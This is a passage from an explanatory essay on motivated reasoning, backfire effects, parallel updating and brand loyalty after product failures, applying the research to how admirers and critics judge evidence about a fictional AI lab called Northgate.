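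Reversing the result may not distinguish bias from rational distrust. Suppose the evaluator had reported 32 per cent, which is as far from the critic's estimate in the other direction, and the critic had moved three-quarters of the way, to 29 per cent. The critic would be trusting the evaluator more when the news is bad for Northgate. That could be bias, but a critic who sincerely suspects the evaluator of favouring Northgate should also give the higher figure more weight, since a friendly evaluator would be unlikely to publish it.

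In 2020, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand criticised the standard experiments on political bias for similar reasons, although they did not conclude that motives have no effect. Saucier, Walter and Demetriades reviewed 143 communication studies in *Thirty years since Kunda* and found a related weakness. Researchers had paid too little attention to the reasoning itself and had measured only a narrow set of responses.

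Some researchers have tried to measure beliefs and wishes separately. Hutmacher and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Celniker and Ditto asked participants whether they thought a policy worked and whether they supported it. Participants then judged the methods of a fictitious study, some of them without knowing its results. Both beliefs and wishes affected their judgments. But the two are still hard to separate, since people's support for a policy may be either a cause or a result of their belief that it works.

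The distinction affects what it takes to change a reader's mind. Druckman and McGrath argue that readers who want accuracy need evidence that meets their standards of credibility, whereas better evidence may not persuade readers with a directional goal unless something also changes or satisfies that goal. Readers who want accuracy can still be misled. In another study that Druckman and McGrath discuss, a video promoting a climate conspiracy theory made both liberals and conservatives less likely to believe that scientists agree about climate change.

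### Experiments that remove the rational explanation

Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, designed an experiment in which a rational person would have no reason to trust one message more than another. Participants first answered a factual question with a number they thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below. They then received a message that their guess was too high or too low, and judged whether its source was truthful.

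Suppose someone's median guess is that a lab's model complies with 10 per cent of malicious requests, and they receive a message saying the true figure is higher. By their own estimate, the message has a 50 per cent chance of being correct. A source that always told the truth would therefore send it with probability 0.5, and so would a source that always lied. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the message gives them no reason to change their opinion of the source. Northgate's warning surprised both readers, but here "higher" and "lower" are equally surprising. An admirer of the lab who consistently finds "lower" more believable is therefore not following Bayes' rule.

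Thaler found politically motivated reasoning on seven subjects, including immigration, crime, climate change and gun laws, but he did not test opinions of AI labs. Neither past experience of the source nor rational suspicion of a surprising message can explain this result. However, the design depends on people reporting their median guesses accurately, and its messages are artificial, since real safety evidence rarely consists of just a statement that the reader's guess is too high.

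Little and Nunnari wanted a test that would work with realistic information, so they varied the order in which people received it. Bayes' rule works by multiplication, so the order of the evidence should not affect the final belief. This holds even if one piece changes the meaning of another, as long as the reader eventually knows both. But if people filter evidence according to what they want to believe, a motive should influence them more if they have it before they see the evidence than if they get it afterward.

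In the first study, 1,500 Americans who identified as Democrats or Republicans judged six real ballot propositions, such as a Colorado plan for ranked-choice voting. Politicians in both parties were split on each proposition, so the researchers could truthfully show either Democrats in favour and Republicans against, or the reverse. Participants also read a short argument for or against the proposition, either before or after seeing the politicians' positions.

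Participants behaved in ways that many people would call biased. Support from their own party's politicians, rather than the other party's, raised their stated chance of voting for a proposition by about 12 percentage points, while a favourable argument, rather than an unfavourable one, raised it by only 5.5 points. They also rated arguments about 10 points higher on a 100-point scale when the arguments matched their initial opinion. But the politicians' support had no more influence when participants saw it first, and the researchers could rule out an extra effect of more than about 1 point. Participants may simply have thought their own party tends to back better policies.

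The second study gave people a side through an assigned task instead of relying on party loyalty. The researchers randomly assigned another 1,500 people to write an argument for or against each of three of these propositions, with a bonus for being persuasive. Some learned their side before reading four pieces of information and others learned it afterwards. People arguing in favour ended up more supportive than those arguing against, by about 7 points if they learned their side after reading and nearly 12 points if they learned it before.

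About half of the extra gap appeared while participants were reading, before they wrote anything. Those who knew their side early were also more likely to use helpful information in their arguments, although a memory test found no significant difference. An order effect alone does not prove that people wanted to believe their own side, as the laundry experiment shows. Participants may have looked for useful material because they had an argument to write, and then been persuaded by what they found.

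Little and Nunnari concluded that arguing activates motivated reasoning more than partisanship does. But they needed fairly neutral propositions, whereas Americans already take sides on many of Thaler's topics, so both results may be right. If the results carry over to AI, someone who mildly prefers one lab's chatbot may read a system card fairly, while someone preparing to defend or attack the lab in public may not. Little and Nunnari suspect that politicians and activists are more prone to this bias than ordinary voters, and suggest that arguing against one's own view could reduce polarization.

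Their design also cannot detect a motive that affected people's beliefs before the experiment began. It cannot measure selective exposure either, because the researchers chose what everyone read.

### Models with and without motives

Limited attention may explain some behaviour that looks motivated. *Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization* (Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues, 2025) compared people with computer models that tracked 2, 10 or 100 possible explanations at once. The researchers first repeated Jern and colleagues' fictional disease task with 314 people. The two-explanation models fitted people's answers best. When the evidence should have pushed participants with different starting beliefs apart, they diverged less than ideal reasoners would, so limited thinking sometimes reduced polarization.

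The researchers then gave 1,206 people a similar problem, such as finding out why the lakes in their home state had become acidic. For half of them, one of the possible answers would raise their taxes by 5 per cent. These participants found the problem more personally relevant, but the cost did not noticeably change how they responded to the test results, and models that included motivated reasoning fitted the data worse than the best model without it. However, a hypothetical tax rise is a weak motive compared with keeping a job or a circle of friends.

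Political views did make a difference before participants saw any results. Liberals and moderates thought human activity was the more likely cause of the acidity, while conservatives favoured neither cause. Gelpí and colleagues suggest that motives may influence which existing knowledge people consider relevant, rather than how they judge new evidence. Little and Nunnari's design would not detect such an influence if it occurred before the experiment.

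In *Bayes or Pascal?*, Rigoli (2026) gives motives a much larger role. In his model, the mind first uses Bayes' rule to estimate how likely each possibility is, and then unconsciously chooses the belief with the best expected consequences. He compares this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because of what they stand to gain if he exists.

Suppose two people read the evidence and each unconsciously estimates a 40 per cent chance that Northgate's model is safe. One is a customer who has built a business on the model and would lose a great deal by abandoning it needlessly. The other is an outsider with no stake in the company. The values in the table are invented.

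| Person and belief | Value if the model is safe | Value if it is unsafe | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer believes it is safe | 10 | 4 | 6.4 |
| Customer believes it is unsafe | 1 | 6 | 4.0 |
| Outsider believes it is safe | 5 | 2 | 3.2 |
| Outsider believes it is unsafe | 2 | 5 | 3.8 |

The customer and the outsider read the evidence in the same way, but the customer ends up believing that the model is safe and the outsider that it is unsafe. Evidence can still change the customer's mind, but only if it lowers the estimated chance of safety below about 18 per cent.

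The model is based on the harm that a mistaken belief would do, so it does not predict simple wishful thinking. Someone who would suffer badly from missing a real danger should overestimate it, even if they hope it isn't there. Rigoli cites an experiment in which participants estimated the chance that a child would pick a poisonous apple in an orchard. They gave higher estimates when the father could act on their estimate by building a fence than when he could do nothing. They may have believed the higher figure or only reported it to be on the safe side. Rigoli presents no new data and accepts that researchers still disagree about how much motives contribute to belief.

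### When stricter scrutiny is reasonable

Hutmacher and colleagues conclude that motivated reasoning is real and researchers have replicated the basic effect many times, but that its causes and mechanisms remain unclear. They consider it plausible that most biased judgments come from both wishes and earlier beliefs.

They also point out that experiments can show which standard people follow when they judge evidence, but not which one they ought to follow, and so cannot settle which judgments are irrational. On one view, a person with good reasons for their opinion should expect opposing evidence to contain more mistakes, and should check it more strictly. On another, the quality of a study depends only on its methods, so a reader should rate it the same whatever it found.

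Even the more permissive view depends on how people formed their opinions. One critic may distrust Northgate after years of comparing its promises with its conduct, and another after a month of reading posts by people who hate it. Both could apply the same strict standard to the company's next notice and follow Bayes' rule exactly from then on, so an experiment that began with the notice would find no difference between them.

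## Experiments with evidence that contradicts political views

People who judge unwelcome evidence more strictly may still change their minds because of it. For more than forty years, psychologists and political scientists have measured how people rate evidence against their views and how far those views then move, and the two measurements often lead to different conclusions. These experiments concern American political questions such as the death penalty and health care, not AI developers.

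### The death penalty experiment of 1979

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, gave the same mixed evidence to 24 supporters and 24 opponents of the death penalty. They chose these students for their strong and consistent opinions after surveying 151 Stanford undergraduates about whether they favoured the death penalty, whether it deterred crime and whether research backed their view.

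Each student read about two invented studies. One compared 14 states before and after they adopted the death penalty, and the other compared ten pairs of neighbouring states in which one state had the death penalty and the other did not. One study indicated that the death penalty deterred murder and the other indicated the opposite. The researchers swapped the methods between students, so the before-and-after comparison supported the death penalty for some and counted against it for others. If supporters and opponents disagreed about which study was better, a general preference for one method could not be the reason.

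The students first saw a card with a study's result and reported how far it had changed their views. They then read about the method and its critics, rated the study, explained their answers in writing and again reported how far their views had changed. All the scales ran from −8 to 8.

| Average rating | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| How well done: study in favour of deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 |
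| How well done: study against deterrence | −1.6 | −0.3 |
| How convincing: study in favour of deterrence | 1.4 | −2.1 |
| How convincing: study against deterrence | −1.8 | 0.1 |

This pattern is called *biased assimilation*, which means judging evidence that fits one's view to be stronger than equally good evidence that does not. The opponents had little enthusiasm even for the study that supported their side, but they thought much less of the other one.

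By the end, supporters said they had moved 1.5 points further in favour of the death penalty, and opponents said they had moved 1.7 points further against it. The researchers concluded that the same mixed evidence had made the two groups disagree more.

The students' earlier answers complicate that conclusion. When they had seen only the result cards, both groups reported moving in the direction of each result. The result in favour of deterrence moved supporters 1.3 points and opponents 0.4 points towards the death penalty, and the result against it moved supporters 0.7 points and opponents 0.9 points away. After reading the details and criticisms, however, each group said that both studies had strengthened its own side. Supporters reported becoming 0.7 points more favourable to the death penalty after reading the study against deterrence. According to Kunda, people need a plausible justification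 before they can reach a conclusion they want, and the criticisms may have given the students one.

### Why self-reported change is a weak measure

The students estimated how much their own views had changed, which is hard to do accurately because they had to remember what they thought earlier and compare it with what they thought now. Someone who has just written out the flaws in an opposing study may feel surer of their opinion and report this as a change, even if they would answer the original question the same way as before.

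The experiment also had no control group, such as similar students who read nothing or only inconclusive studies. The researchers therefore could not separate the effect of the evidence from that of spending an hour thinking about the death penalty.

Later researchers measured the change in opinion directly, by asking people for their opinion before and after they saw the evidence and calculating the difference. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) ran four studies with essays on two controversial issues. Biased assimilation was substantial and correlated with the changes that people reported. On the death penalty, people again reported moving apart, and those with extreme views generally reported larger shifts, but the polarisation appeared only in these self-reports. In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, Guess and Coppock (2018) reviewed the replications of the 1979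 experiment, including this one, and found that none of those using the direct measure had shown the two sides moving apart.

Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, distinguished people who moved from a moderate position to an extreme one from those who started neutral and ended with a moderate opinion. The second group had formed an opinion rather than hardened an existing one. Kuhn and Lao counted only the first change as polarisation, and found that it occurred but was infrequent.

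One-sided evidence against people's views has not done much to strengthen those views either. In *Testing the Marshall Hypothesis and Its Antithesis* (2010), researchers gave 187 undergraduates information that either supported or opposed the death penalty. Initial opponents became less opposed, while supporters did not change significantly.

People can judge evidence unfairly and still learn from it. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found that people spent longer on arguments that contradicted their beliefs and were more critical of them. Bardolph and Coulson (2017), in *Belief Updating and Argument Evaluation*, measured both argument ratings and opinions in 124 students, using six issues that included abortion, animal testing and school uniforms. Each student read six arguments in favour on one issue, six against on another, three of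 each on a third, and none on the other three.

The more strongly students held an opinion, the more their ratings favoured arguments on their own side. But their opinions moved towards whichever side the arguments supported, and on average did not move when the arguments were mixed. Their opinions moved most in response to arguments they rated highly, whether or not they had agreed with the position beforehand. Students with weaker convictions moved towards the middle after reading, while those with strong convictions did so no more than on issues they had read nothing about.

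### The backfire effect

The 1979 result suggested that mixed evidence could push people's views further apart. In 2010, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that a factual correction could strengthen the false belief it was meant to correct. They showed students mock news articles, some with a correction. Conservatives who read that Iraq had not had weapons of mass destruction became more convinced that such weapons had been found. The idea of this backfire effect soon spread well beyond political science, and it seemed to mean that correcting people was pointless or even counterproductive.

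In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter (2019) looked for the same effect on a far larger scale. Across five experiments with more than 10,100 people, they tested corrections on 52 issues, choosing polarised subjects on which backfire seemed most likely. None of the corrections reliably made people believe the falsehood more. Guess and Coppock noted that in an earlier version, which covered 36 corrections, only one had appeared to backfire.

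A few studies have found that messages can backfire. Nyhan and colleagues found in 2014 that correcting myths about vaccines could make people already wary of vaccines less willing to vaccinate, and a 2015 study found the same. Another researcher found in 2016 that some ways of presenting climate change pushed Republicans away from the message. These studies measured what people intended to do or which policies they supported, whereas Wood and Porter measured whether people accepted a fact. A parent could accept that a claim about a vaccine is false and still come away thinking about its side effects.

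Backfire is therefore rare on average, but averages could hide a few people who moved away from the evidence among the many who moved toward it. Even a real case of backfire would not prove that the person was biased. For example, the critic who suspected Northgate of advertising imaginary dangers was following Bayes' rule when they became less worried after the lab's warning.

### Moving in parallel

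Even if evidence rarely pushes people away, it might persuade only those who already agree with it. Guess and Coppock tested this in three experiments, randomly assigning who saw which evidence. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so any later difference in their opinions should come from the evidence. The researchers calculated that difference separately for people who had supported each policy beforehand and those who had opposed it.

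The death penalty experiment reused the 1979 materials with updated dates and added a third kind of study that reached no clear conclusion. According to the corrected figures in the paper's *Errata*, 686 people took part. Each read two studies, and the pairs ranged from both against deterrence to both in favour. Reading two studies in favour instead of two against raised people's belief that the death penalty reduces crime. The increase was about one point on a seven-point scale for both supporters and opponents of the death penalty.

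Supporters and opponents differed more in how far their views on the death penalty itself moved. The same change in evidence made supporters 0.68 points more favourable but opponents only 0.23 points, and neither kind of study had a statistically significant effect on opponents' attitudes. Someone can believe that executions deter murder and still oppose them on moral grounds.

Guess and Coppock also repeated the 1979 analysis on the 118 participants who had read one study from each side. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty both rated the study that favoured their view as better and more convincing. Supporters said they had moved 2.6 points further in favour of the death penalty, and opponents said they had moved 3.1 points further against it. This replicated the 1979 result almost exactly, even though the randomised comparison in the same experiment showed both groups moving towards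 the evidence. Guess and Coppock attribute the difference mainly to the lack of a control group in 1979. Their randomised comparison produced the same result whether they used people's own reports of change or measured it directly.

In the minimum wage experiment, 1,169 people watched pairs of videos for or against an increase. Two unfavourable videos lowered the hourly minimum that people thought right by about $1.70 among supporters of an increase and $0.70 among opponents. Two favourable videos raised it by about $1.40 among supporters and $0.60 among opponents, although the last figure is uncertain. Both groups moved in the direction the videos argued for, but supporters moved considerably more. The videos mentioned particular wages, which may have influenced the numbers people gave.

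The gun control experiment was a harder test. It used a nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans and began about ten days after a gunman killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando in 2016. Charts about the effects of gun laws barely changed which specific policies people preferred. Evidence against gun control lowered support for stricter laws in general by 7 or 8 percentage points among people who had favoured them, and by a statistically insignificant 2 or 3 points among those who had not. The people with most reason to resist the evidence changed their views most, though their support also had more room to fall, since nearly all of them had started out in favour.

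Across the three experiments, 23 of 24 main estimates were in the direction of the evidence, and 11 were statistically significant. Some theories predict backfire among people with extreme views, strong party loyalties or a special interest in the issue. The researchers checked each of these groups and found no backfire.

Coppock (2019) argued in *Persuasion in Parallel* that people with very different opinions respond to information by moving in the same direction and by about the same amount, a pattern called *parallel updating*. One of his experiments used a newspaper article in which Senator Rand Paul proposed replacing the US tax code with a flat tax of 14.5 per cent. Without the article, Republicans supported the idea more than Democrats did, by over one point on a seven-point scale among about 1,000 people recruited online and by about 2.5 points among policy professionals such as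 journalists, lawyers and political staff. The article raised support by between half a point and one point in both parties and both samples.

Coppock describes typical effects as small, around 5 percentage points for an article, video or summary of a scientific finding. After ten days, a third to a half of the effect remains. He has much less evidence about what happens later.

Different groups' opinions also sometimes move in the same direction over many years. Between 2001 and 2017, support for same-sex marriage rose in all 19 groups of Americans that the Pew Research Center tracked, by an average of about 1.6 percentage points a year. It rose faster among Democrats (2.1 points a year) than among Republicans (1.2). On abortion, however, the two parties held similar views in the 1970s and 1980s and have moved apart since. Neither trend shows how people responded to a particular piece of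 evidence. The abortion gap, for example, could have grown because people changed parties to match their views.

### How both sides can learn while the gap remains

Suppose an admirer of Northgate puts the probability that its model is dangerous at 20 per cent, and a critic puts it at 67 per cent. Several independent evaluators then test the model, and each reports a fault. Both readers trust the evaluators and agree that such a report is twice as likely if the model is dangerous as if it is safe, so each report doubles both readers' odds that the model is dangerous.

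| Reports of a fault | Admirer's probability of danger | Critic's probability of danger | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 67% | 47 |
| One | 33% | 80% | 47 |
| Two | 50% | 89% | 39 |
| Three | 67% | 94% | 27 |
| Four | 80% | 97% | 17 |

After the first report, both readers have raised their estimates by 13 points, so the gap between them is unchanged. A pollster who measured only that gap would conclude that the report had changed nobody's mind. The readers may also accuse each other of ignoring the evidence, because the admirer still thinks the model is probably safe and the critic still thinks it is probably dangerous.

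The gap closes only as more reports come in, because the critic is already almost certain and can't become much more so. The later reports also need to be independent. If the second evaluator repeated the first one's test on the same faulty equipment, neither reader should double their odds again.

### Party loyalty and party cheerleading

In most of these experiments, people judged the evidence without hearing their party's position on it. Outside a laboratory, people often learn that position first. Political scientists call this information a *cue*.

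Cohen (2003) argued in *Party over Policy* that people support a policy when it seems to fit the values they share with their group. He argued that they can judge this fit from the policy's content, but more often learn it from other people. In his experiments, students judged welfare proposals by their content when they did not know the parties' positions, but when they knew them, they tended to follow their own party, whether the proposal was generous or strict.

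People may rely on party cues because they have little other information. When John Bullock gave participants a fuller description of a policy, in experiments published in 2011, its content influenced them at least as much as their party's position did. The balance varies between studies. In Little and Nunnari's experiment on ballot propositions, party support influenced people more than a short argument did.

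A cue can influence people without making them ignore arguments. In a 2023 study, Tappin, Berinsky and Rand gave American partisans arguments against the position of their party's leader, Donald Trump or Joe Biden. The leader's position influenced people, often more than the arguments did, but the arguments were about as persuasive whether or not people knew that their leader disagreed. Participants seem to have treated the leader's view and the argument as separate pieces of information and taken both into account.

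Cues can also move two groups in opposite directions, which arguments rarely do. An endorsement that raises support for a policy in one party may lower it in the other. Coppock illustrates this with an imagined Thanksgiving dinner at which an uncle argues for a wall on the Mexican border. His progressive relative ends up liking him much less. The relative also becomes slightly more opposed to the wall, because it now seems even more like something that people they dislike would want. But some of the uncle's arguments made sense, so the relative becomes slightly more willing to spend money on other border security, though someone who heard only the shouting would probably miss this.

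Survey answers may exaggerate how far apart the parties are on matters of fact. A Republican who says the economy did badly under a Democratic president may believe it, or may only want to criticise the other side. Researchers call the latter *expressive responding*, or cheerleading. In 2015, Bullock and colleagues offered some participants small payments for correct answers to such questions. The gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank sharply, and it shrank further when participants could also earn money by admitting they did not know.

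The payments suggest that much of the original gap was cheerleading and some of the rest was guesswork. However, participants who want the money may give the answer they expect the researchers to mark as correct, even if they don't believe it, so paid answers may understate real disagreement.

### When the setting turns hostile

If people usually move towards the evidence, the older findings of stubborn resistance need explaining. Kim (2025), in *Evidence Can Change Partisan Minds but Less So in Hostile Contexts*, suspected that the setting was responsible. Taber and Lodge, for instance, deliberately chose arguments that would provoke strong feelings. In a 2018 experiment by Bail and colleagues, partisans who saw opposing views on Twitter became more attached to their own, but they may also have seen a lot of abuse.

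Kim's first experiment, in 2016, was about the Affordable Care Act, the health insurance law often called Obamacare. About 1,500 people read either an unrelated text or an article claiming that the law was slowing or speeding up the growth of health costs. Some articles gave strong national evidence, and others gave weaker evidence, such as smaller differences or local figures. Kim chose costs because Democrats and Republicans considered them equally important, so differing priorities could not easily explain a difference in their reactions.

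Democrats and Republicans both shifted their views towards the evidence, even when it went against their party. The articles reduced the gap between the parties' overall views of the law by about 4 percentage points on average. Weak evidence moved people less than strong evidence. It did not make them more biased, even though it should have been easier to explain away.

The articles changed participants' opinion of how President Obama had handled health care, but not their opinion of him as president. When Kim contacted participants again after about 80 and 160 days, most of the effects were no longer detectable. Participants forgot evidence that favoured their own party as easily as evidence against it.

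The second experiment, in 2018, had 4,506 participants and added hostility in two ways. Before reading about the law, some partisans wrote about why they were dissatisfied with their own party, while others wrote about why they preferred it and disliked the opposing party. The articles were either civil or included insults, such as calling Republicans in Washington "idiotic", but both versions gave the same facts.

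| Average move towards the evidence | Calm setting | Hostile setting |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence against one's own party | 6 points | 3 points |
| Evidence for one's own party | 4 points | 7 points |

The calm setting combined the self-critical writing task with a civil article. A setting with any hostile element counted as hostile. Reading the same facts widened the gap between the parties by about 5 points on average in the hostile settings, while the gap narrowed slightly in the calm one. A civil article in favour of the law raised support by 6 points among Republicans who had criticised their own party, but had no effect on those who had just written about what they disliked in the Democrats.

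Kim argued that the second experiment isolates motivated reasoning better than earlier studies because participants were randomly assigned to the writing task. The two groups had the same knowledge and values on average, so differences in these could not explain why one group resisted. The insulting articles are weaker evidence for this argument, since a reader might reasonably doubt the accuracy of someone who writes insults. The writing task did not change the article, but it may have reminded people of particular facts as well as stirring up their feelings.

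Kim also compared the results with a simulation of unbiased Bayesian readers. People's responses were close to the simulation in calm settings but not in hostile ones. People in hostile settings were more resistant to evidence against their party, but on average they still moved towards what the evidence supported. Both experiments used volunteers from an online platform, and the main results concern a single law.

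The amount of evidence may matter as well. In 2010, Redlawsk, Civettini and Emmerson asked whether people who keep learning bad things about a favoured candidate eventually think less of the candidate. They proposed that a little bad news makes supporters back the candidate more strongly, but that beyond an *affective tipping point* they begin to accept the bad news. Guess and Coppock pointed out that the evidence for the initial rise in support is thin, because the effects of small amounts of bad news were too small to distinguish from zero. Large amounts clearly lowered people's opinions, which supports the idea that the effects of bad news accumulate.

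### From parties to companies

People can criticise evidence without ignoring it. Experiments have found this on subjects as different as executions and school uniforms, so it probably also applies to evidence about AI companies. Angry comments under a news story are therefore a poor guide to whether an evaluation has changed anyone's mind. To find out, researchers would have to compare people who had read the evaluation with similar people who had not.

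People may also change their particular beliefs about a company more easily than their general attitude towards it. Kim's participants changed their minds about a law but not about the president who signed it. Similarly, a report of leaked customer data might change what an admirer of Northgate thinks of one of its models, or of its data protection, but barely change their opinion of the company. That would not necessarily be stubborn, because one report is only a small part of what they know about Northgate.

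Hostility seems most likely to matter where people argue about AI labs in public. If a critic posts an accurate test result and insults everyone who uses the model, those users may be less willing to accept the result. This is a guess based on experiments on party politics, where the insults were aimed at a group that people had often belonged to for years.

Opinions of companies could be easier or harder to change than opinions of parties. Many people have no settled view of any AI lab, so a first piece of evidence might move them by more than the 5 points that Coppock considers typical. But customers and investors may be harder to persuade because they have money at stake, unlike most readers of an article about a flat tax. Party cues would apply directly only where opinions of a lab follow party lines, and Anthropic's dispute with the US government may encourage that alignment.

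The source of the evidence makes the biggest difference. Participants in the death penalty experiments read studies by invented academics who had nothing to gain from the result. A system card comes from the company readers are judging, so their prior attitude affects how much they trust the evidence as well as what they hope it will show. The admirer and the critic updated equally on the evaluators' first report because both trusted the evaluators, but the admirer updated much more than the critic on Northgate's own warning. Parallel updating is reasonable to expect when both sides trust whoever ran the tests, but much less so when a lab reports on itself.

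## Studies of brand loyalty when a product proves harmful

Marketing researchers have studied whether customers who like a brand forgive it after a *product-harm crisis*, the public discovery that a product is defective or dangerous. Most of their evidence concerns ordinary goods and services, such as peanut butter, investment funds and flights. When OpenAI withdrew its AI model GPT-4o in 2025, some devoted users turned against the company, but they were angry about losing the product, not about any harm it had done them.

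### How commitment affects the reading of bad news

*Brand commitment* is a customer's wish to stay with a brand. It often leads to repeat purchases, but people also buy repeatedly for other reasons. A programmer may use Northgate's model every day only because their employer pays for it.

Ahluwalia, Burnkrant and Unnava published three studies in *Consumer Response to Negative Publicity* (2000) on how people process bad news about brands they like and use. In the first two, the researchers found that people's commitment to a brand changes how much the news affects them. They used this finding to design replies a company could give, which they tested in the third study.

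Commitment can protect a brand in two ways. Committed customers argue against bad news about the brand, for instance by questioning its accuracy or thinking of the brand's good points. They also see the news as less *diagnostic*, meaning less useful for telling good companies from bad ones. Other customers usually give bad news more weight than good news, partly because it seems more diagnostic. Careful and careless food companies both sell many harmless jars, so people learn much more about a company from a contaminated jar than from a harmless one.

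Diagnosticity is close to what the likelihood ratio measures. Suppose two users of Northgate's model both think there is a 30 per cent chance that the lab is careless, and then learn that the model has leaked customer data. The uncommitted user thinks 60 per cent of careless labs and 15 per cent of careful ones would have such a leak. The likelihood ratio is 4, so their estimate that Northgate is careless rises to 63 per cent. The committed user thinks leaks are common even at careful labs, affecting 50 per cent of them and 60 per cent of careless ones. Their ratio is 1.2, so their estimate rises only to 34 per cent. Both accept that the leak happened but disagree about how common leaks are at careful labs, which someone could check.

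If committed customers already think of their own objections to a bad report, a company's reply may matter more to everyone else. MarketingProfs, a website for marketers, advises companies to answer uncommitted customers by disputing the report's accuracy. An AI developer could follow this advice only if the report were wrong, because evaluators can often repeat a test and publish the result.

Some of this loyalty is reasonable. A person who has used a model a thousand times without trouble has evidence that a newcomer lacks, so one bad report should change their opinion less than a newcomer's. But that experience is evidence only about faults they would have noticed. A user would know if Northgate's model kept crashing, but probably not if it sent their data to a stranger.

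### Expectations, reputation and blame

Prior attitudes also affect how people interpret a company's response to a fault. In the field survey and two laboratory experiments reported in *Impact of Product-Harm Crises on Brand Equity* (Dawar and Pillutla, 2000), consumers interpreted a company's response according to what they had expected of the company. Their expectations and the response together affected brand equity, the extra value a product has because of its brand name, after the crisis. If Northgate withdrew its leaking model and offered refunds, an admirer might think the company was taking responsibility, while a critic might think it was trying to avoid a lawsuit.

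Klein and Dawar reported in 2004 that people who thought a company was socially responsible blamed it less for a harmful product, and that the amount of blame affected their opinion of the brand. A similar process could help an AI lab with a reputation for caution. Its admirers might attribute a leak to an unforeseeable attack but see the same leak at a less admired lab as negligence.

Coombs and Holladay, who study crisis communication, earlier found that a bad reputation made a crisis worse but saw little sign that a good one helped. They tested for a protective effect again in 2006 and found it only for organisations with very favourable reputations. Rea, Wang and Stoner were more optimistic in *When a brand caught fire* (2014), concluding that continuous investment in brand equity can reduce the damage. If the 2006 finding applies to AI, a developer cannot count on much forgiveness just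 because the public trusts it more than its rivals.

### When the news is too bad to excuse

In *Enough Is Enough! When Identification No Longer Prevents Negative Corporate Associations*, Einwiller, Fedorikhin and colleagues (2006) tested when loyalty stops protecting a company. They asked 210 shoppers at a San Diego mall to imagine inheriting $50,000 that was invested with Conscience Funds, an invented company. The shoppers read a flier about its policy of choosing socially responsible investments, then rated eight statements such as "Conscience Funds shares my values". The researchers used the ratings to divide the shoppers into strong and weak identifiers. People identify with a company when they see it as reflecting who they are, and the researchers regard this identification as a source of commitment.

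Each shopper then read one of three made-up newspaper articles about the earnings of 163 funds. Conscience Funds ranked 82nd, 117th or last, and analysts advised readers to hold their shares, consider selling or sell immediately, respectively. Strong identifiers viewed the company more favorably than weak identifiers did when it ranked 117th, but the two groups viewed it equally unfavorably when it ranked last.

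Einwiller and colleagues explain the result with Kunda's point about plausible justifications. A fund that finishes 117th may have had an unlucky year, but it is hard to find an excuse for one that finishes last and loses its investors' money.

The shoppers had known the company for only a few minutes, so their attachment was probably much weaker than a long-standing customer's. The bad news also had nothing to do with the reason they liked it. The researchers chose financial results because readers would probably see them as separate from social responsibility. Someone who admires an AI lab for its safety work and then reads that it ignored a safety alarm learns that it lacks the quality they admired, which might destroy their goodwill sooner.

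Liu, Wang and Wu (2009), in *Moderators of the negativity effect*, found a similar limit in people's opinions of a retailer. Commitment and identification both softened the effect of moderately bad publicity, but neither did so when the publicity was extremely bad.

In these two studies, loyal customers ended up as critical as everyone else. For *Product Recalls and the Moderating Role of Brand Commitment* (2014), Germann and colleagues combined a laboratory experiment with an event study, a method that usually measures how share prices react to an announcement. They found that high commitment softened the response to low-severity recalls but worsened the response to severe ones. They described commitment as a reservoir of goodwill in the first case and a liability in the second.

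### Loyal customers who feel betrayed

Jeremy Dorosin, a loyal Starbucks customer, bought a defective espresso machine there as a wedding present. When Starbucks did not resolve his complaint to his satisfaction, he paid for a series of advertisements in the Wall Street Journal criticising the company. Yany Grégoire and Robert Fisher used his story to introduce their research on why good customers sometimes spend time and money punishing a company.

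*The effects of relationship quality on customer retaliation* (2006) began with two competing predictions. The first, "love is blind", was that customers with a strong relationship with a company would want less revenge than other customers if they thought the company could not have prevented the failure. The second, "love becomes hate", was that they would want more revenge if they thought the company could have prevented it. The evidence supported the first prediction, but research had given the second only limited support.

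Grégoire and Fisher (2007), in *Customer betrayal and retaliation*, then surveyed air travellers who had complained to the Canadian Transportation Agency. The agency stepped in only after an airline had failed to resolve a problem for 60 days, so everyone in the sample had suffered both a failure and a poor attempt to fix it. The travellers described their relationship with the airline before the failure, how fairly it had treated them, and what they did next.

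The researchers defined betrayal as a customer's belief that a company has intentionally broken the rules of their relationship. The results supported their prediction that betrayal would be strongest when customers thought both the compensation and the airline's handling of the complaint were unfair, and that a good earlier relationship would make it stronger still. Travellers who felt betrayed were more likely to abuse staff, criticise the airline to friends or seek publicity, and also to keep demanding a remedy.

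The pattern was specific to betrayal. According to the publisher's notes to *Customer betrayal and retaliation*, a strong earlier relationship did not significantly increase anger or dissatisfaction in the same way. Betrayal also had less effect on whether travellers stopped flying with the airline than on whether they tried to punish it. A company could therefore keep some customers who feel betrayed, even while they campaign against it.

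The sample leaves out every loyal customer who tolerated a cancelled flight or accepted an apology. The survey can show that the more loyal travellers felt more betrayed once a dispute had gone badly wrong, but not how often loyal customers have such disputes. The travellers also described their earlier relationship with the airline from memory, after falling out with it, and may have exaggerated how good it had been.

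*When Your Best Customers Become Your Worst Enemies* (2014) reported that people who had complained online about a company wanted less revenge as time passed, but became more determined to avoid it. An AI developer could likewise assume that critics who have stopped protesting have forgiven it, when they still don't trust it.

These results suggest that loyal customers are more likely to forgive a minor fault that the company could not have prevented, and more likely to feel betrayed by a serious fault that the company could have prevented and that it then handled unfairly. If hackers used an unknown flaw to steal a few of Northgate's records and the lab warned its customers within a day, its admirers would have reasons to stay loyal. If managers had instead switched off an alarm and then refused to compensate the victims, those admirers might become its harshest critics.

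Repetition probably matters too, but researchers know less about it. Basar (2020) noted that earlier work had focused on how consumers react to a single instance of bad publicity. A second leak at Northgate should be stronger evidence of an underlying problem than the first, since bad luck becomes a less convincing explanation each time. But people might dismiss it more easily if it came from the same badly run team.

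### What customers buy after a recall

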